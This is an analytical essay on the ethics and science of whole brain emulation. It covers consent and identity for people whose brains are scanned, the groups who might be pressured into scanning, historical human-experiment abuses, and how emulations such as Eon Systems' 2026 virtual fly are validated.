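
### The comparison with assisted suicide

Several writers, including Sandberg and the philosopher Francesca Minerva in joint work, compare preservation with assisted dying. As German and colleagues summarise the argument, both end a patient's suffering, but doctors who preserve a brain are trying to keep the patient in existence. Several of the usual objections to assisted dying, such as that doctors intend the patient's death, would then not apply.

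The comparison with assisted suicide is less favourable on consent. A patient who chooses a destructive scan wants to wake up but may simply die, whereas assisted suicide almost certainly gives patients the death they want. Patients considering a scan therefore need a better explanation of what can go wrong, even though the act that kills them may be the same.

German and colleagues also draw on a 2020 ruling by Germany's constitutional court, which protects a competent adult's right to end their life with help, whether or not they are ill. They argue that someone who can understand and choose a death after which their brain is destroyed can surely understand and choose one after which it is preserved. This argument works for preservation, which takes nothing more from anyone, but it doesn't cover running an emulation, because that may create someone who can be harmed.

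### Would the volunteer survive?

If the copy is the same person as the original, the volunteer is agreeing to a dangerous treatment; otherwise, they are agreeing to die so that someone very like them can exist. People could reasonably agree to either, but they need to know which it is, and nobody can tell them.

Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners whether an emulation done as well as possible would be genuine revival. Of the 46 people invited, 22 replied, including researchers, clinicians and administrators. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards yes, and 13 of those mostly or fully expected it. Five (23%) at least leaned towards no, and one was unsure. The team recruited through a biostasis conference and its own contacts, and it warns that such people are likely to be optimistic.

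Philosophers are more evenly split on a similar puzzle, in which a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. In a survey McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40% called this death and 35% called it survival. More neuroscience probably won't settle the question, since a perfect duplicate would remember being the original whichever view is right.

A developer shouldn't promise survival. It should tell volunteers that informed people disagree about whether the copy would be them, and ask whether they would still go ahead if it turned out to be someone else. A volunteer who says no is betting their life on the philosophical claim that they would survive as the copy. They may be entitled to make that bet, but a salesperson shouldn't talk them into it. Nectome lets its clients choose the revival method, and they can rule out destructive scanning. Anyone who later scanned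 a client who had ruled it out would be overriding that client's refusal, however good the copy was.

### Signing for the copy

The copy has interests of its own, but it did not consent to being created. The best reason for letting the original decide on its behalf is that the two would want the same things. One of McKenzie's respondents argued that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would be enthusiastic too, while a copy of someone with doubts could be distressed to find itself running on a computer. This is a good reason to scan only people who like the idea.

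It is weaker as a general permission. If the copy is faithful, the original's wishes are good evidence of what the copy will want when it first wakes, but poor evidence of what it will want after ten years of work. The original is also guessing about a life that no one has lived. Someone might happily agree to being copied and then hate being one of a thousand copies.

Their views about deletion could change too. McKenzie and colleagues report that some supporters of emulation regard every copy as a distinct person, whose deletion would be a death. Others, including Hayworth, think identity lies mostly in memories, so deleting a copy may be acceptable if its memories survive elsewhere. An original who holds the second view might sign a contract allowing deletion, but a copy facing deletion may well have adopted the first view. In that case, it seems wrong to hold the copy to the contract.

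Consent to changes is a special problem because a developer could edit a copy until it approved of the editing. Hayworth's story suggests a sensible limit. When his patient wakes in 2098, he can't remember his past and panics, and specialists adjust the emulation until his memories return and he feels like himself. After that, he decides what else to change. An original can reasonably consent in advance to repairs that restore them, but further changes should require the copy's agreement beforehand. Even the repairs involve a lot of trust, because the specialists can read the patient's mind well enough to know when he is lying, and they decide when he is ready to hear about the world outside.

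Sale is the easiest case, because the original can't sign over ownership of the copy to a developer on either view of identity. If the copy is the same person as the original, the original is selling themselves, and courts generally won't enforce such a contract. If the copy is someone else, the original has no right to sell them.

### The dying volunteer

These concerns are largely unimportant for a volunteer who is about to die and would have chosen assisted dying anyway. That person gives up a few bad weeks for a chance, however small, of a long future. In the Dutch figures German and colleagues cite, ALS patients who had an assisted death didn't survive for a significantly shorter time than those who didn't, which suggests that most chose it very late.

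The objection is weaker for people who die early to protect their brains. Hayworth's patient may have given up several good months, or even years. Other people can lose something too, because Nectome stores only whole bodies, so its clients can't donate their hearts, livers or kidneys. They could if only the brain were preserved. The volunteer may also be risking more than the rest of their life, because an emulation that goes badly could create a confused or suffering copy, which could suffer for longer than the original had left to live.

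Preservation also weakens the case for scanning a dying person straight away. Sixteen of the 22 practitioners thought that a well-fixed brain would probably still have traceable wiring after 50 years in a refrigerator. On average, the same group put the chance that the storage organisation would fail at 33%. Even so, a patient whose brain has been fixed can wait for the technology to improve, so any hurry to scan it this year is usually the developer's.

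### What haste would remove

A waiting period gives a volunteer time to have second thoughts. The Erlangen patient chose brain preservation about ten months before she died, and German and colleagues want doctors to take consent only after a period of reflection. Like an honest explanation, a waiting period adds little time to a project that lasts years. A team would be tempted to skip it when a particularly valuable volunteer was close to death, or when a rival was about to scan someone first.

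Independent advocates slow a project down because they ask questions and sometimes say no. The person being scanned needs an advocate they can talk to without the developer in the room. The copy also needs one, appointed before the scan and with the power to stop a run of the emulation, because the copy may wake too confused to object.

Proving the method in animals takes the longest. Song spent nine months developing the original method and nine years adapting it to human deaths. She first thought preservation might work if it began within two hours of death, and if that had been true, she would probably have tried to bring it into hospices across the country. Electron microscope images of animal and human brains showed that two hours was too long. A company racing a competitor might have started working in hospices before checking this, and its clients would have died wrongly believing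 that their brains would be preserved.

Emulation needs a tougher test than preservation does, such as copying an animal and showing that the copy remembers something the original learned. No one has come close to doing this. Nectome suggests that clients might refuse to be uploaded until 1,000 other people have tried it and liked it. Waiting would be sensible for any one client, but it can't protect the first thousand. Even in Hayworth's optimistic story, the smooth revivals of 2098 depend on "extensive experiments" on the first human volunteers, who would have only the animal results to go on.

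## Where the people to be scanned would come from

The number of early volunteers a programme needs depends on how often the procedure fails, which nobody knows. As an illustration, suppose that each attempt to preserve and scan a brain has a 5% chance of producing data good enough to build on, and that one attempt's result doesn't affect the next.

### How many brains

If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, which here is 20. A programme that stopped at 20 brains would have about a 36% chance (0.95<sup>20</sup>) of no successes. For a 95% chance of at least one success, it needs 59 brains, the smallest whole number *n* for which 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> is no more than 0.05 (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4).

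| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Average number of brains to the first success | Brains needed for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 |
| 20% | 5 | 14 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 |

The weakest assumption is that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. Teams learn from their mistakes, which would reduce the number of brains needed. But if the fixative destroys something essential, which McKenzie's practitioners considered a real possibility, every attempt would fail for the same reason, however many brains were used.

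If a clot blocks the preservative, the surgeon starts too late, or the microscopes ruin a stretch of tissue, the team needs to scan another person, who will die in the process. If the model is wrong, the engineers still have the images, so they can trace the wiring again and refit the model as often as they like without another death, though the copies might suffer in those runs.

If a copy doesn't work, the team may be unable to tell whether the scan or the model is at fault, and might ask for another brain when it should have spent another year on the software. Cost would limit how often this could happen, since nobody is going to pay for 59 human scans at anything like $100 billion each. A programme would more likely preserve many brains, examine small samples from each, and scan only the best one or two. Most of the deaths would then come at the preservation stage, where the programme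 would need people who die at a convenient time and their talents would matter little.

### Patients who are expected to die

Terminal patients are the obvious source. A project could recruit them without threats because they are often desperate and tend to assume that whatever a doctor offers is meant to help them.

The American plutonium experiments are a well-documented case of doctors exploiting that assumption. In August 1944 a vial burst in the face of Don Mastick, a chemist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and he swallowed some of the plutonium inside. The laboratory had no way to measure how much had stayed in his body. By March 1945, urine tests suggested that other workers might be at or over the safety limit. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which the US government set up to investigate such research, doctors injected 18 hospital patients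 between 1945 and 1947 with plutonium that nobody expected to benefit them. The doctors measured how much plutonium the patients excreted so that workers' exposure could be estimated from urine tests.

The table gives ACHRE's account of what they were told.

| Hospital | Patients | What the patients probably knew |
|---|---|---|
| Rochester | 11 | Nothing about the experiment |
| Chicago | 3 | That the injection "was not necessarily for the benefit of the patients but might help other people" |
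| California | 3 | At most, that it was a new substance resembling some that doctors used to control growth |
| Oak Ridge | 1 | Nothing he had agreed to, according to a doctor who claimed to have injected him |

Officials who reopened the matter in 1974 found charts for 16 of the 18 patients. Only one chart contained any evidence of consent, and it belonged to the only patient injected after the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that took over the bomb programme, began to require consent. According to Los Alamos Science, the laboratory's own publication, there is no documented evidence that any of the patients fully understood what the doctors were doing. One of the California patients was too young to consent. *Survival, Causes of Death, and Estimated Tissue Doses* (Rowland and Durbin, 1975) lists him as a four-year-old boy with cancer of the knee.

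In its 1995 report, ACHRE judged the injections unethical because the doctors had deceived people and used them merely as a means to an end. It accepted that the motives were worker safety and national security, and that the results still protect nuclear workers. It also saw no reason the researchers couldn't have found willing subjects, since members of the public had written to the Commission volunteering for radiation research. The deception may therefore have gained the project very little.

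The Commission then hid what had happened. In February 1947 one of its officers advised against releasing a report on the injections for fear of "a devastating lawsuit". ACHRE notes that the reasons had little to do with national security. That same year the Commission told its researchers to get consent in future. The later, fuller report on the injections was unavailable to the public until 1971. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's view that the secrecy and the later dishonesty probably did more damage than the radiation.

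These experiments are good evidence that respected doctors on an urgent project will use dying patients without asking them properly, but weaker evidence that they would kill them. The doses were too small to make anyone ill at the time, and the doctors could inject patients without their noticing anything odd, whereas a fatal scan is much harder to hide. Emulation also differs in offering the patient some chance of benefit, which could make abuse easier. Telling the Chicago patients that the injection was "not necessarily" for their benefit was misleading, because it had no prospect of benefiting them, but a recruiter for a scan could truthfully say "this might save you."

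Doctors may also misjudge how long a patient will live. The plutonium researchers worried that the injections could cause cancer ten or twenty years later, and they tried to avoid this partly by choosing patients they expected to die sooner. Rowland and Durbin traced 17 of the 18 patients and found that eight had lived for at least eight years, and four were still alive in 1975. None of the known causes of death seemed related to plutonium. Some of the patients had been misdiagnosed, and others had chronic illnesses that were never certain to kill them soon. One man, injected at 58, lived to 79. Misjudging his prognosis exposed him to a risk of cancer, but if the doctors had been scanning his brain, they would have ended his life more than twenty years early.

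Patients are easiest to use when they have nobody to object for them. Between 1953 and 1957, doctors in an experiment run by Massachusetts General Hospital and Oak Ridge National Laboratory injected uranium into 11 patients with terminal conditions. One had arrived unconscious after an injury and was never identified. A programme that accepted consent from "a representative" could end up scanning people like him, whose representative would be whoever the hospital appointed.

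### Prisoners

An execution happens at a time fixed in advance, as good preservation seems to require. The closest precedent is the Visible Human Project, for which the US National Library of Medicine commissioned digital images of an entire male and an entire female body. *The Visible Human Project*, by Hildebrandt, Champney and Cornwall, quotes the anatomists as wanting someone aged between 21 and 60 who had died without traumatic injury or infectious disease. Few such bodies are available, and the Los Angeles Times' *Dead Killer Becomes Online Body of Knowledge* says the search took two and a half years. It ended on death row in Texas, where some fairly young and healthy men had decided to leave their bodies to science. Lethal injection had made their organs unusable for transplant, so the anatomists weren't competing with hospitals for the bodies.

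Texas executed Joseph Paul Jernigan, a 39-year-old murderer, on 5 August 1993. Seven hours later his body was in a laboratory in Colorado. A team there scanned and froze it, then spent nine months cutting it into 1,871 slices, each a millimetre thick, and photographing them.

Jernigan had signed the consent form of the state's anatomical board. Accounts of his motives differ. Hildebrandt and colleagues list three reported ones: sparing his family the cost of a burial, doing some good after a life of crime, and becoming famous. According to SBS's *Reconstructing a Murderer*, a prison chaplain talked him into donating his body, and he never knew about the project that received it. Nobody seems to have forced him. But he gave only vague consent to what became a very specific and very public use of his body. The organisers meant to keep him anonymous, but reporters identified him from the published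 details of his death. Companies still sell anatomy software built on the images, usually without mentioning where they came from.

The anatomists' specification made prisoners attractive candidates, and an emulation programme's specification would do the same. The comparison fails on the most important point, though, because Texas would have executed Jernigan whatever the anatomists did, and the photographs of his body couldn't become conscious, whereas an emulation might.

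A condemned prisoner has good reason to accept a scan, since a 5% chance of some kind of survival is better than none. It would be strange to deny the prisoner that chance merely because the alternative is so bad. The better objection is that the state sets the alternative. If executions supplied a programme that the government badly wanted to succeed, officials would have a reason to keep the death penalty and to resist late appeals. Victor Spitzer, who led the Colorado team, told a reporter that he didn't condone execution but didn't "believe in wasting resources either". That attitude is defensible when it concerns one body, but it becomes dangerous once a project depends on a steady supply.

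Prisoners serving life sentences might be promised that the copy would go free. They would have to trust whoever held the file to keep that promise, and the holder could confine a copy more completely than any prison can confine a person.

### Brains from a killing programme

In Nazi Germany, researchers built collections from the brains of murdered people, without their consent. *A short history of German neurology* reports that the so-called euthanasia programme killed 70,000 or more mentally ill patients. Many of the brains went to the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Brain Research in Berlin, where Julius Hallervorden examined about 700 of them and carried out some of the dissections himself. The Max Planck Society's *Victims database goes online* reports that researchers working for the institute's parent body and others added brains or tissue from at least 1,350 people to their collections.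 About half of the "euthanasia" victims were children under ten. The historian Paul Weindling, interviewed in Leopoldina's *An empirical basis for Nazi coercion research for the first time*, calls brain research a fixed part of the coerced research of the period.

It is less clear how far the scientists' demand for brains encouraged the killing. The Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's *Full transparency about institute´s history* accepts that Hallervorden and his fellow director Hugo Spatz "supported and allowed" the murders. *Renaming of Hallervorden–Spatz disease* identifies four of the victims in Spatz's files but can't establish whether he asked for their brains or just received them. All four had epilepsy, while Spatz was mainly studying brain injuries. This is slight evidence that he hadn't ordered their brains.

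The scientists accepted the brains they were given and kept using them into the 1960s, long after the regime had gone. That is worrying enough for emulation. A company that would never kill anyone might still buy well-preserved brains from a foreign clinic without checking the consent forms carefully, particularly if a rival was already buying them.

The comparison shouldn't be pushed much further. The German state was murdering people for ideological reasons and would have done so without any brain research. The pathologists also needed only tissue from their victims. Someone who wants a working copy of a person, rather than just practice at preservation, needs that person's skills and, later, the copy's cooperation.

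### Soldiers, employees and the programme's own staff

Soldiers are healthy and used to accepting danger when asked, and the armed forces have already tested and trained them. Even when an officer only asks for volunteers, a soldier may worry that refusing will hurt their chances of promotion or lose them the unit's respect. If the project is secret, the soldier can't consult anyone outside it.

The American military has long had consent rules, but ACHRE concluded that government agencies in general did little to make theirs work. ACHRE traces an army regulation on "volunteers" for medical research to the 1920s, and the navy wanted "informed volunteers" by 1932. In 1953 the Secretary of Defense issued a Top Secret memorandum adopting the consent principle of the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that came out of the trials of Nazi doctors. The army issued an unclassified version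 a few months later, but researchers at the atomic bomb tests seem to have followed parts of it in only some experiments. When the army's surgeon general extended the policy to all research on volunteers, contractors received it as a "nonmandatory guide".

That is a reason to distrust a secret programme's assurances, but it isn't evidence that soldiers would agree to die in a laboratory. Accepting a risk of death is quite different from accepting a procedure that is certain to kill you, and a decent officer would also see the difference.

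Firms could put financial pressure on employees to be scanned. A firm could offer a pension to a dying worker's family, or let staff know that copies of the first person scanned will work in every office and everyone else will need to find another job. It could also make scanning an expected part of a senior role. NASA's 1972 consent rules are a faint precedent for treating research as part of the job, since they allowed exceptions for some groups, including astronauts.

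The programme's staff understand the odds better than any outsider, but they are also likely to believe in the project, and they would have to refuse in front of colleagues who had given years to it. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) would bar staff and their families from being scanned. They borrow the idea from the Human Genome Project, which stopped its laboratories' workers from donating DNA because they might feel pressured. They also argue that nobody could stay objective while emulating a friend.

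The ban seems right for a project in a hurry, although it turns away the best-informed volunteers and leaves the risk to people who know less. A programme could share some of what its staff know by asking them, anonymously, whether they would agree to be scanned at the current odds, and showing the answers to everyone it recruits for scanning.

### Whom to upload first

Feygin and colleagues want the person to be scanned to be chosen carefully, because they expect the first emulation to become superintelligent and to start out with that person's character. They would consider only volunteers aged 21 to 65, and would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, dementia, certain psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for a violent crime. They are looking for someone happy, compassionate and averse to conflict, preferably with experience in AI research.

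Applicants would write an essay about why they want to be uploaded, then take a series of tests made a bit tedious on purpose to put off the half-hearted. Finally, a small group would live with the research team for as long as the money lasted, so that the researchers could get to know them and the candidates had time to withdraw.

These criteria appear to protect vulnerable people, since they exclude violent prisoners and confused patients. Firms would probably use similar criteria for the commercial reasons Hanson gives, so the people who are easiest to coerce are often not the ones a programme most wants to copy.

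The first problem with relying on this is that a preference for agreeable people selects for those who find it hard to refuse. Someone kind and averse to conflict, who has passed months of tests and made friends with the researchers, may feel unable to let them down on the last day. Feygin and colleagues intend the long stay to make withdrawal easier, and for some candidates it would. Withdrawal would be easier still if candidates lived somewhere else and the person who accepted their withdrawal didn't work for the project.

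The other problem is that the scan may destroy the brain. Feygin and colleagues mostly write as if the original person survives, and they sensibly propose lifelong support for someone whose secrets are all stored in a file. If the scan kills, they are asking a happy, healthy researcher to die. With a 5% chance of success, the programme would also have a 95% chance of losing the candidate it had searched the world for, so it would be much better off practising on other people first.

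Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of working, and the programme keeps practising until one succeeds, learning enough to raise the chosen candidate's chance to 80%. That would take 20 practice subjects on average, 19 of whom would die without producing a usable scan. Practice subjects would not need to be brilliant or compassionate, but they would need a reasonably healthy brain and a death at the right moment. Patients planning an assisted death and prisoners awaiting execution could most readily meet both requirements. Feygin and colleagues also hope to upload several people from different cultures in the first round, so that the copies and their originals have company. If the chance of success stayed at 5%, five successes would take 100 people on average.

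Strict criteria for the first upload could therefore move vulnerable people into the trials, where the risk is highest and nobody is checking their character. Similarly, in the plutonium injection experiments, the Chicago doctors gave the highest doses and took care to choose only terminal patients. American consent rules also tended to cover healthy volunteers before they covered the sick.

After the animal tests, surgeons could learn the human anatomy on bodies donated after ordinary deaths. The programme would probably still need some planned deaths, since preservation may have to start within minutes. The fairest source is patients who have already arranged an assisted death for other reasons, provided they know they are practice subjects.

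The thousands of people who have signed up for preservation may well be enough to supply 59, but few of them will die in any given year. If 5,000 people had signed up and 1% died annually, that would be 50 deaths, most of them too sudden or in the wrong place for prompt preservation. If one in ten could be preserved promptly, reaching 59 would take about 12 years. A programme with a rival close behind would be tempted to look elsewhere for people to scan, and could do so while still choosing its first upload with great care.

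## Checking an emulation before trusting it

Once a scanned brain runs as software, its developers have to find out whether they have copied the original or built something that only acts like it. They can skip this test and offer a demonstration instead. A good example is the dispute that followed Eon Systems' announcement in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fly.

### What a test has to show

In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on emulating brains, would score a virtual fly on how closely its neurons' firing matches a living fly's. The virtual fly would get no extra credit for reaching food faster. A robot in a maze, by contrast, succeeds if it finds its way out, whatever goes on in its software.

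Developers have to compare the model with recordings they did not use to build it. A model with enough adjustable settings can match almost any recording it was fitted to, so a good match to those recordings is little evidence that the model is accurate. Developers also have to allow for the brain's own noise, and one sensible way is to measure how consistently the animal's neurons respond to the same stimulus. If a neuron's responses to the same smell on two occasions have a correlation of 0.8, a model whose predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.75 is doing very well, while one that reaches only 0.4 has failed to capture part of the neuron's behavior.

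The fly brain model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) passed a test of roughly this kind. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that helps trigger grooming, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78, so the wiring suggests that either could excite it. The model predicted that only the first group would do so strongly. The team then used light to switch on each group in genetically altered flies, and the grooming neuron responded as predicted.

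The emulation also has to match the animal when the animal is doing nothing in particular, which Carboncopies considers more important than matching it during a task. Shiu's model can't pass that test because its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them.

Disturbing the brain, for example with a drug, can expose errors in an emulation that normally cancel out. Suppose a neuron receives 12 units of excitation and 2 of inhibition, while its model receives 50 and 40. Both have a net input of 10, so they fire alike. If a drug halves the inhibition in both, the net inputs become 11 and 30.

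A copy of an individual also needs that individual's memories. Flies can learn to avoid a smell, so researchers could train each of ten flies to avoid one of two smells, chosen by coin toss, and then scan them. People who don't know which smell each fly learned to avoid would run the copies. A generic fly model would be right about half the time and would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. This test scores behaviour, but it is a good one because the right answer depends on what that particular fly learned. A human volunteer could leave sealed answers to private questions. Mixing in questions about events that never happened could catch a copy that invents memories.

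Nobody could check the internal activity of an emulated human brain very thoroughly, because the best recordings from living people cover only around a hundred neurons at a time. Developers would have to show in animals that their method reproduces brain activity accurately, and then trust that it does the same for humans.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Behaviour is easier to film and score than neural activity, but it can reveal very little about the mechanism that produces it. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) demonstrated this with the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-part pattern that a small group of neurons in the lobster's stomach nervous system produces.

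They reduced the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. Two of the neurons came in five versions and the third in six. Four synapses could have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, ranging from absent to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell. That gives 5<sup>6</sup> × 6<sup>4</sup> = 20,250,000 possible circuits. They simulated them all and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

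| What the circuit had to do | Circuits that did it | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Fire in the right order in every cycle | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Also match the lobsters' normal range on 15 measures, mostly of timing | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 452,516 surviving circuits were very different from one another. All 150 combinations of model neurons appeared among them, and every synapse but one covered its full range of strengths. As a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues picked three of these circuits and looked for others that came within 10% of each on all 15 measures. They still found hundreds of matches for each, and most synapses in those groups still varied over their whole range.

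The team also found that circuits with identical synapses could produce quite different rhythms, or no proper rhythm, if their neurons differed. A connectome alone may therefore not be enough to emulate a circuit.

Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, used their own experiments and models to question whether real circuits vary this much from one animal to another. They may be right, since a computer can try combinations that never occur in a real lobster. But even if they are, that wouldn't help a modeller who has to infer the settings from the rhythm alone. The problem also appears in newer models. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of model pyloric circuits selected for similar timing, in which seven of the 15 settings still covered more than 94% of their allowed range.

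Disturbing the circuits should distinguish some of these lookalikes. Prinz and colleagues suggested requiring each circuit to keep working under neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons and synapses behave), which could rule out more of them. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* later took 100 model circuits with different settings and similar rhythms, and changed the settings to see how well each rhythm held up. The rhythms withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels. If the same is true of larger brains, the absence of ion channels from electron microscope images is a serious gap.

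### The fly that Eon Systems built

On 8 March 2026 Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom and then eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". His co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, who had already posted a version of the video, called the fly "a copy of a biological brain", according to torre.news' *Scientists complete first-ever ‘virtual brain upload’*.

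Two days later, Eon Systems explained in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that it had built the fly by joining existing models. The brain model was Shiu's. For vision, Eon used a 2024 model by Lappalainen and colleagues, which covers 64 cell types and combines the fly's wiring with training on a visual task. The body was NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a real one. Eon slightly modified the walking controllers that came with it, which had been trained to imitate real flies.

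The brain and body exchanged information every 15 milliseconds:

1. Something happened in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust landing on an antenna, and the software switched on the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model worked out which other neurons would fire.
3. The software read a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and turned their activity into commands such as "walk forward", "turn" or "groom". It read feeding from the neurons that move the mouthparts.
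4. The controllers carried out the commands, and the fly's movement changed what it sensed next.

Eon was fairly open about the limits. It described the visual activity as "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did. The team chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron should affect movement, and used only a few of the more than 1,000 such neurons in a real fly. Learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing. Eon also warned against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

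Andregg also acknowledged that the fly couldn't form long-term memories, and that the team couldn't trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body that went with the brain. These are large omissions for an uploaded animal, and probably far more people saw the announcement than read the technical post.

### What the percentages measured

Andregg didn't explain the 91%, but it matches a result in the 2024 paper. Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of their model's predictions, and 91% agreed with experiments. The predictions included which neurons respond to sugar and whether silencing a neuron makes a fly less likely to extend its mouthparts to drink. They came from a brain model with no body, and Shiu's team published them about 17 months before Eon announced its fly. Eon has not published a comparison of the virtual fly's behaviour with a real fly's.

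torre.news gives another figure, reporting that the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That number probably comes from one part of the same work, in which Shiu's team switched on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and checked whether the fly lifted its rostrum, the largest segment of its mouthparts.

| | Real flies lifted the rostrum | Real flies didn't |
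|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a lift | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no lift | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%. However, only 14 of the types cause a lift, so a model that always predicted "no lift" would have been right about the other 92, or 87%. It is more informative that Shiu's model found ten of those 14, with only one false alarm. Its accuracy on predictions outside this experiment was 84%.

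Validation is also useful when the model fails, and here it found two specific things that the next model needs. Switching on a type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies lift the rostrum, probably because it quietens another neuron that was holding the movement back. The model couldn't reproduce this because that other neuron was already silent in the model. The model also failed on a type called Usnea. The team suspected that Usnea relies on neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that the model leaves out. When they disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides in those cells, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced.

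### A body that already knows how to walk

A virtual body can hide flaws in a brain emulation. The controllers in NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body, move the legs in a realistic gait whenever they receive a command to walk, so even a badly timed signal from the brain produces a normal-looking step. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that output from a random number generator, or from a model of some other animal's brain, could be made to look like fly behaviour in the same way. The virtual world can also hide flaws, because there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment. A short program with rules such as "groom when dusty" and "eat when touching food" could probably produce similar-looking behaviour.

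Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team tested part of this criticism by putting a model of a roundworm's nervous system in charge of a virtual fly body, as described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. They linked the two with an artificial neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for getting closer to a goal. The virtual fly walked, even though roundworms have no legs.

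The team's paper, *The digital sphinx*, appears on the website of the journal eLife with comments from three reviewers, who liked the warning but thought the experiment needed better controls. Brunton's team had written, without testing it, that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's. One reviewer asked them to test such a network or to shuffle the worm's connections. Others pointed out that a worm crawls rhythmically, so the trained network might have been turning a real worm rhythm into steps. One also asked how the team would have recognised a meaningless model if they had started with a fly's brain and hadn't known the answer in advance.

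A good first test is to shuffle the model's connection strengths and check whether it still produces the same behavior. Shiu's team did this in 2024. They stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons in their model and checked whether the neuron that lifts the rostrum fired. It fired in every simulation with the real connection strengths but in only one of 100 with shuffled strengths, so the response clearly depended on the wiring. Eon has published no such test for the walking fly, and Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in the same way might produce walking.

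The sphinx may be an imperfect guide to Eon's fly, because accounts differ on how Eon connected the brain model to the body. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, while Eon says it chose the links by hand and trained the controllers by imitation. The code could settle this, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had released only the brain model, not the part that connects it to the body.

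Hayworth, who hopes that preserved brains will one day be uploaded, also called the video misleading. He wrote on X that fly researchers still lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and that completing one could take decades. In his view, a real upload would have more than 100,000 neurons all behaving as they do in a living fly doing the same thing.

In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, wanted Eon to compare the simulated fly's behaviour with real data using clearly defined measures, and noted that "the fly does not fly." Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said in the same article that the model was missing the neurons' neurotransmitters and the strengths of their connections. That is a little harsh, since the model uses predicted neurotransmitters and estimates connection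 strengths from synapse counts, though neither is a direct measurement.

Andregg stood by his claim. He told The Verge that the fly wasn't a perfect replica, that Eon had never said it was, and that there are different levels of upload. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded more, telling The Transmitter that it was fair to call the fly "not a full blown copy" and suggesting "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

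Andregg has a point about levels, because how faithful a copy needs to be depends on its purpose. But if a copy with no long-term memory and a way of walking taken from another source counts as an upload, then Shiu's 2024 model would count too, and people learn almost nothing from the word. Eon says it is drafting a framework for specifying an emulation's fidelity. That could help a lot if the company publishes each model's level before announcing it as an upload.

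### Practising on invented brains

Researchers can't easily check one another's reconstructions, because they don't fully understand any real brain and so have no correct circuit to compare them with. The Carboncopies Foundation is trying to solve this problem with its Brain Emulation Challenge. The organisers build a virtual piece of brain tissue whose circuit they know completely, then generate the kinds of data a microscope or electrode would collect from it. Entrants try to reconstruct the circuit from the data, and the organisers score each attempt and point out the errors. The circuits get harder in stages.

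The foundation compares this to ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped computer vision improve quickly. The foundation also suggests that entrants treat the data as if it came from a newly discovered species, whose neurons might represent information in unexpected ways. This should discourage them from filling gaps with their existing beliefs about brains. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* proposes a similar continuous public competition for neuroscience data.

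A team that fails on a virtual brain certainly shouldn't be scanning a person, and the test can show this without any deaths. Passing would show less. If the organisers leave out a type of chemical signalling because nobody knows it matters, a method that ignores it could still get full marks. Only tests on a real animal can reveal that sort of mistake.

### From worms to primates

A cautious programme would work through increasingly complex animals, and would move on only when the copies passed.

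| Animal | What it adds to the test | What success would justify | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Activity across a whole, very small nervous system | Trying the method on a fly | Whether it works for larger brains |
| Fruit fly | An individual's memories, and behaviour such as navigation | Trying it on a simple vertebrate | Whether it works when neurons are harder to identify one by one |
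| Larval zebrafish | A vertebrate brain in which researchers can record most of the activity | Starting on a mammal | Whether it works for a mammal's cortex |
| Mouse | Cortex, lasting memories and responses to psychiatric drugs | Using copies in some medical research, and considering primates | Whether it captures anything like a human personality |
| Primate | A large brain, with complex social behaviour and long-lasting habits | A first human attempt, with a volunteer who knows the results | Language, life stories, and whether the person feels like themselves |

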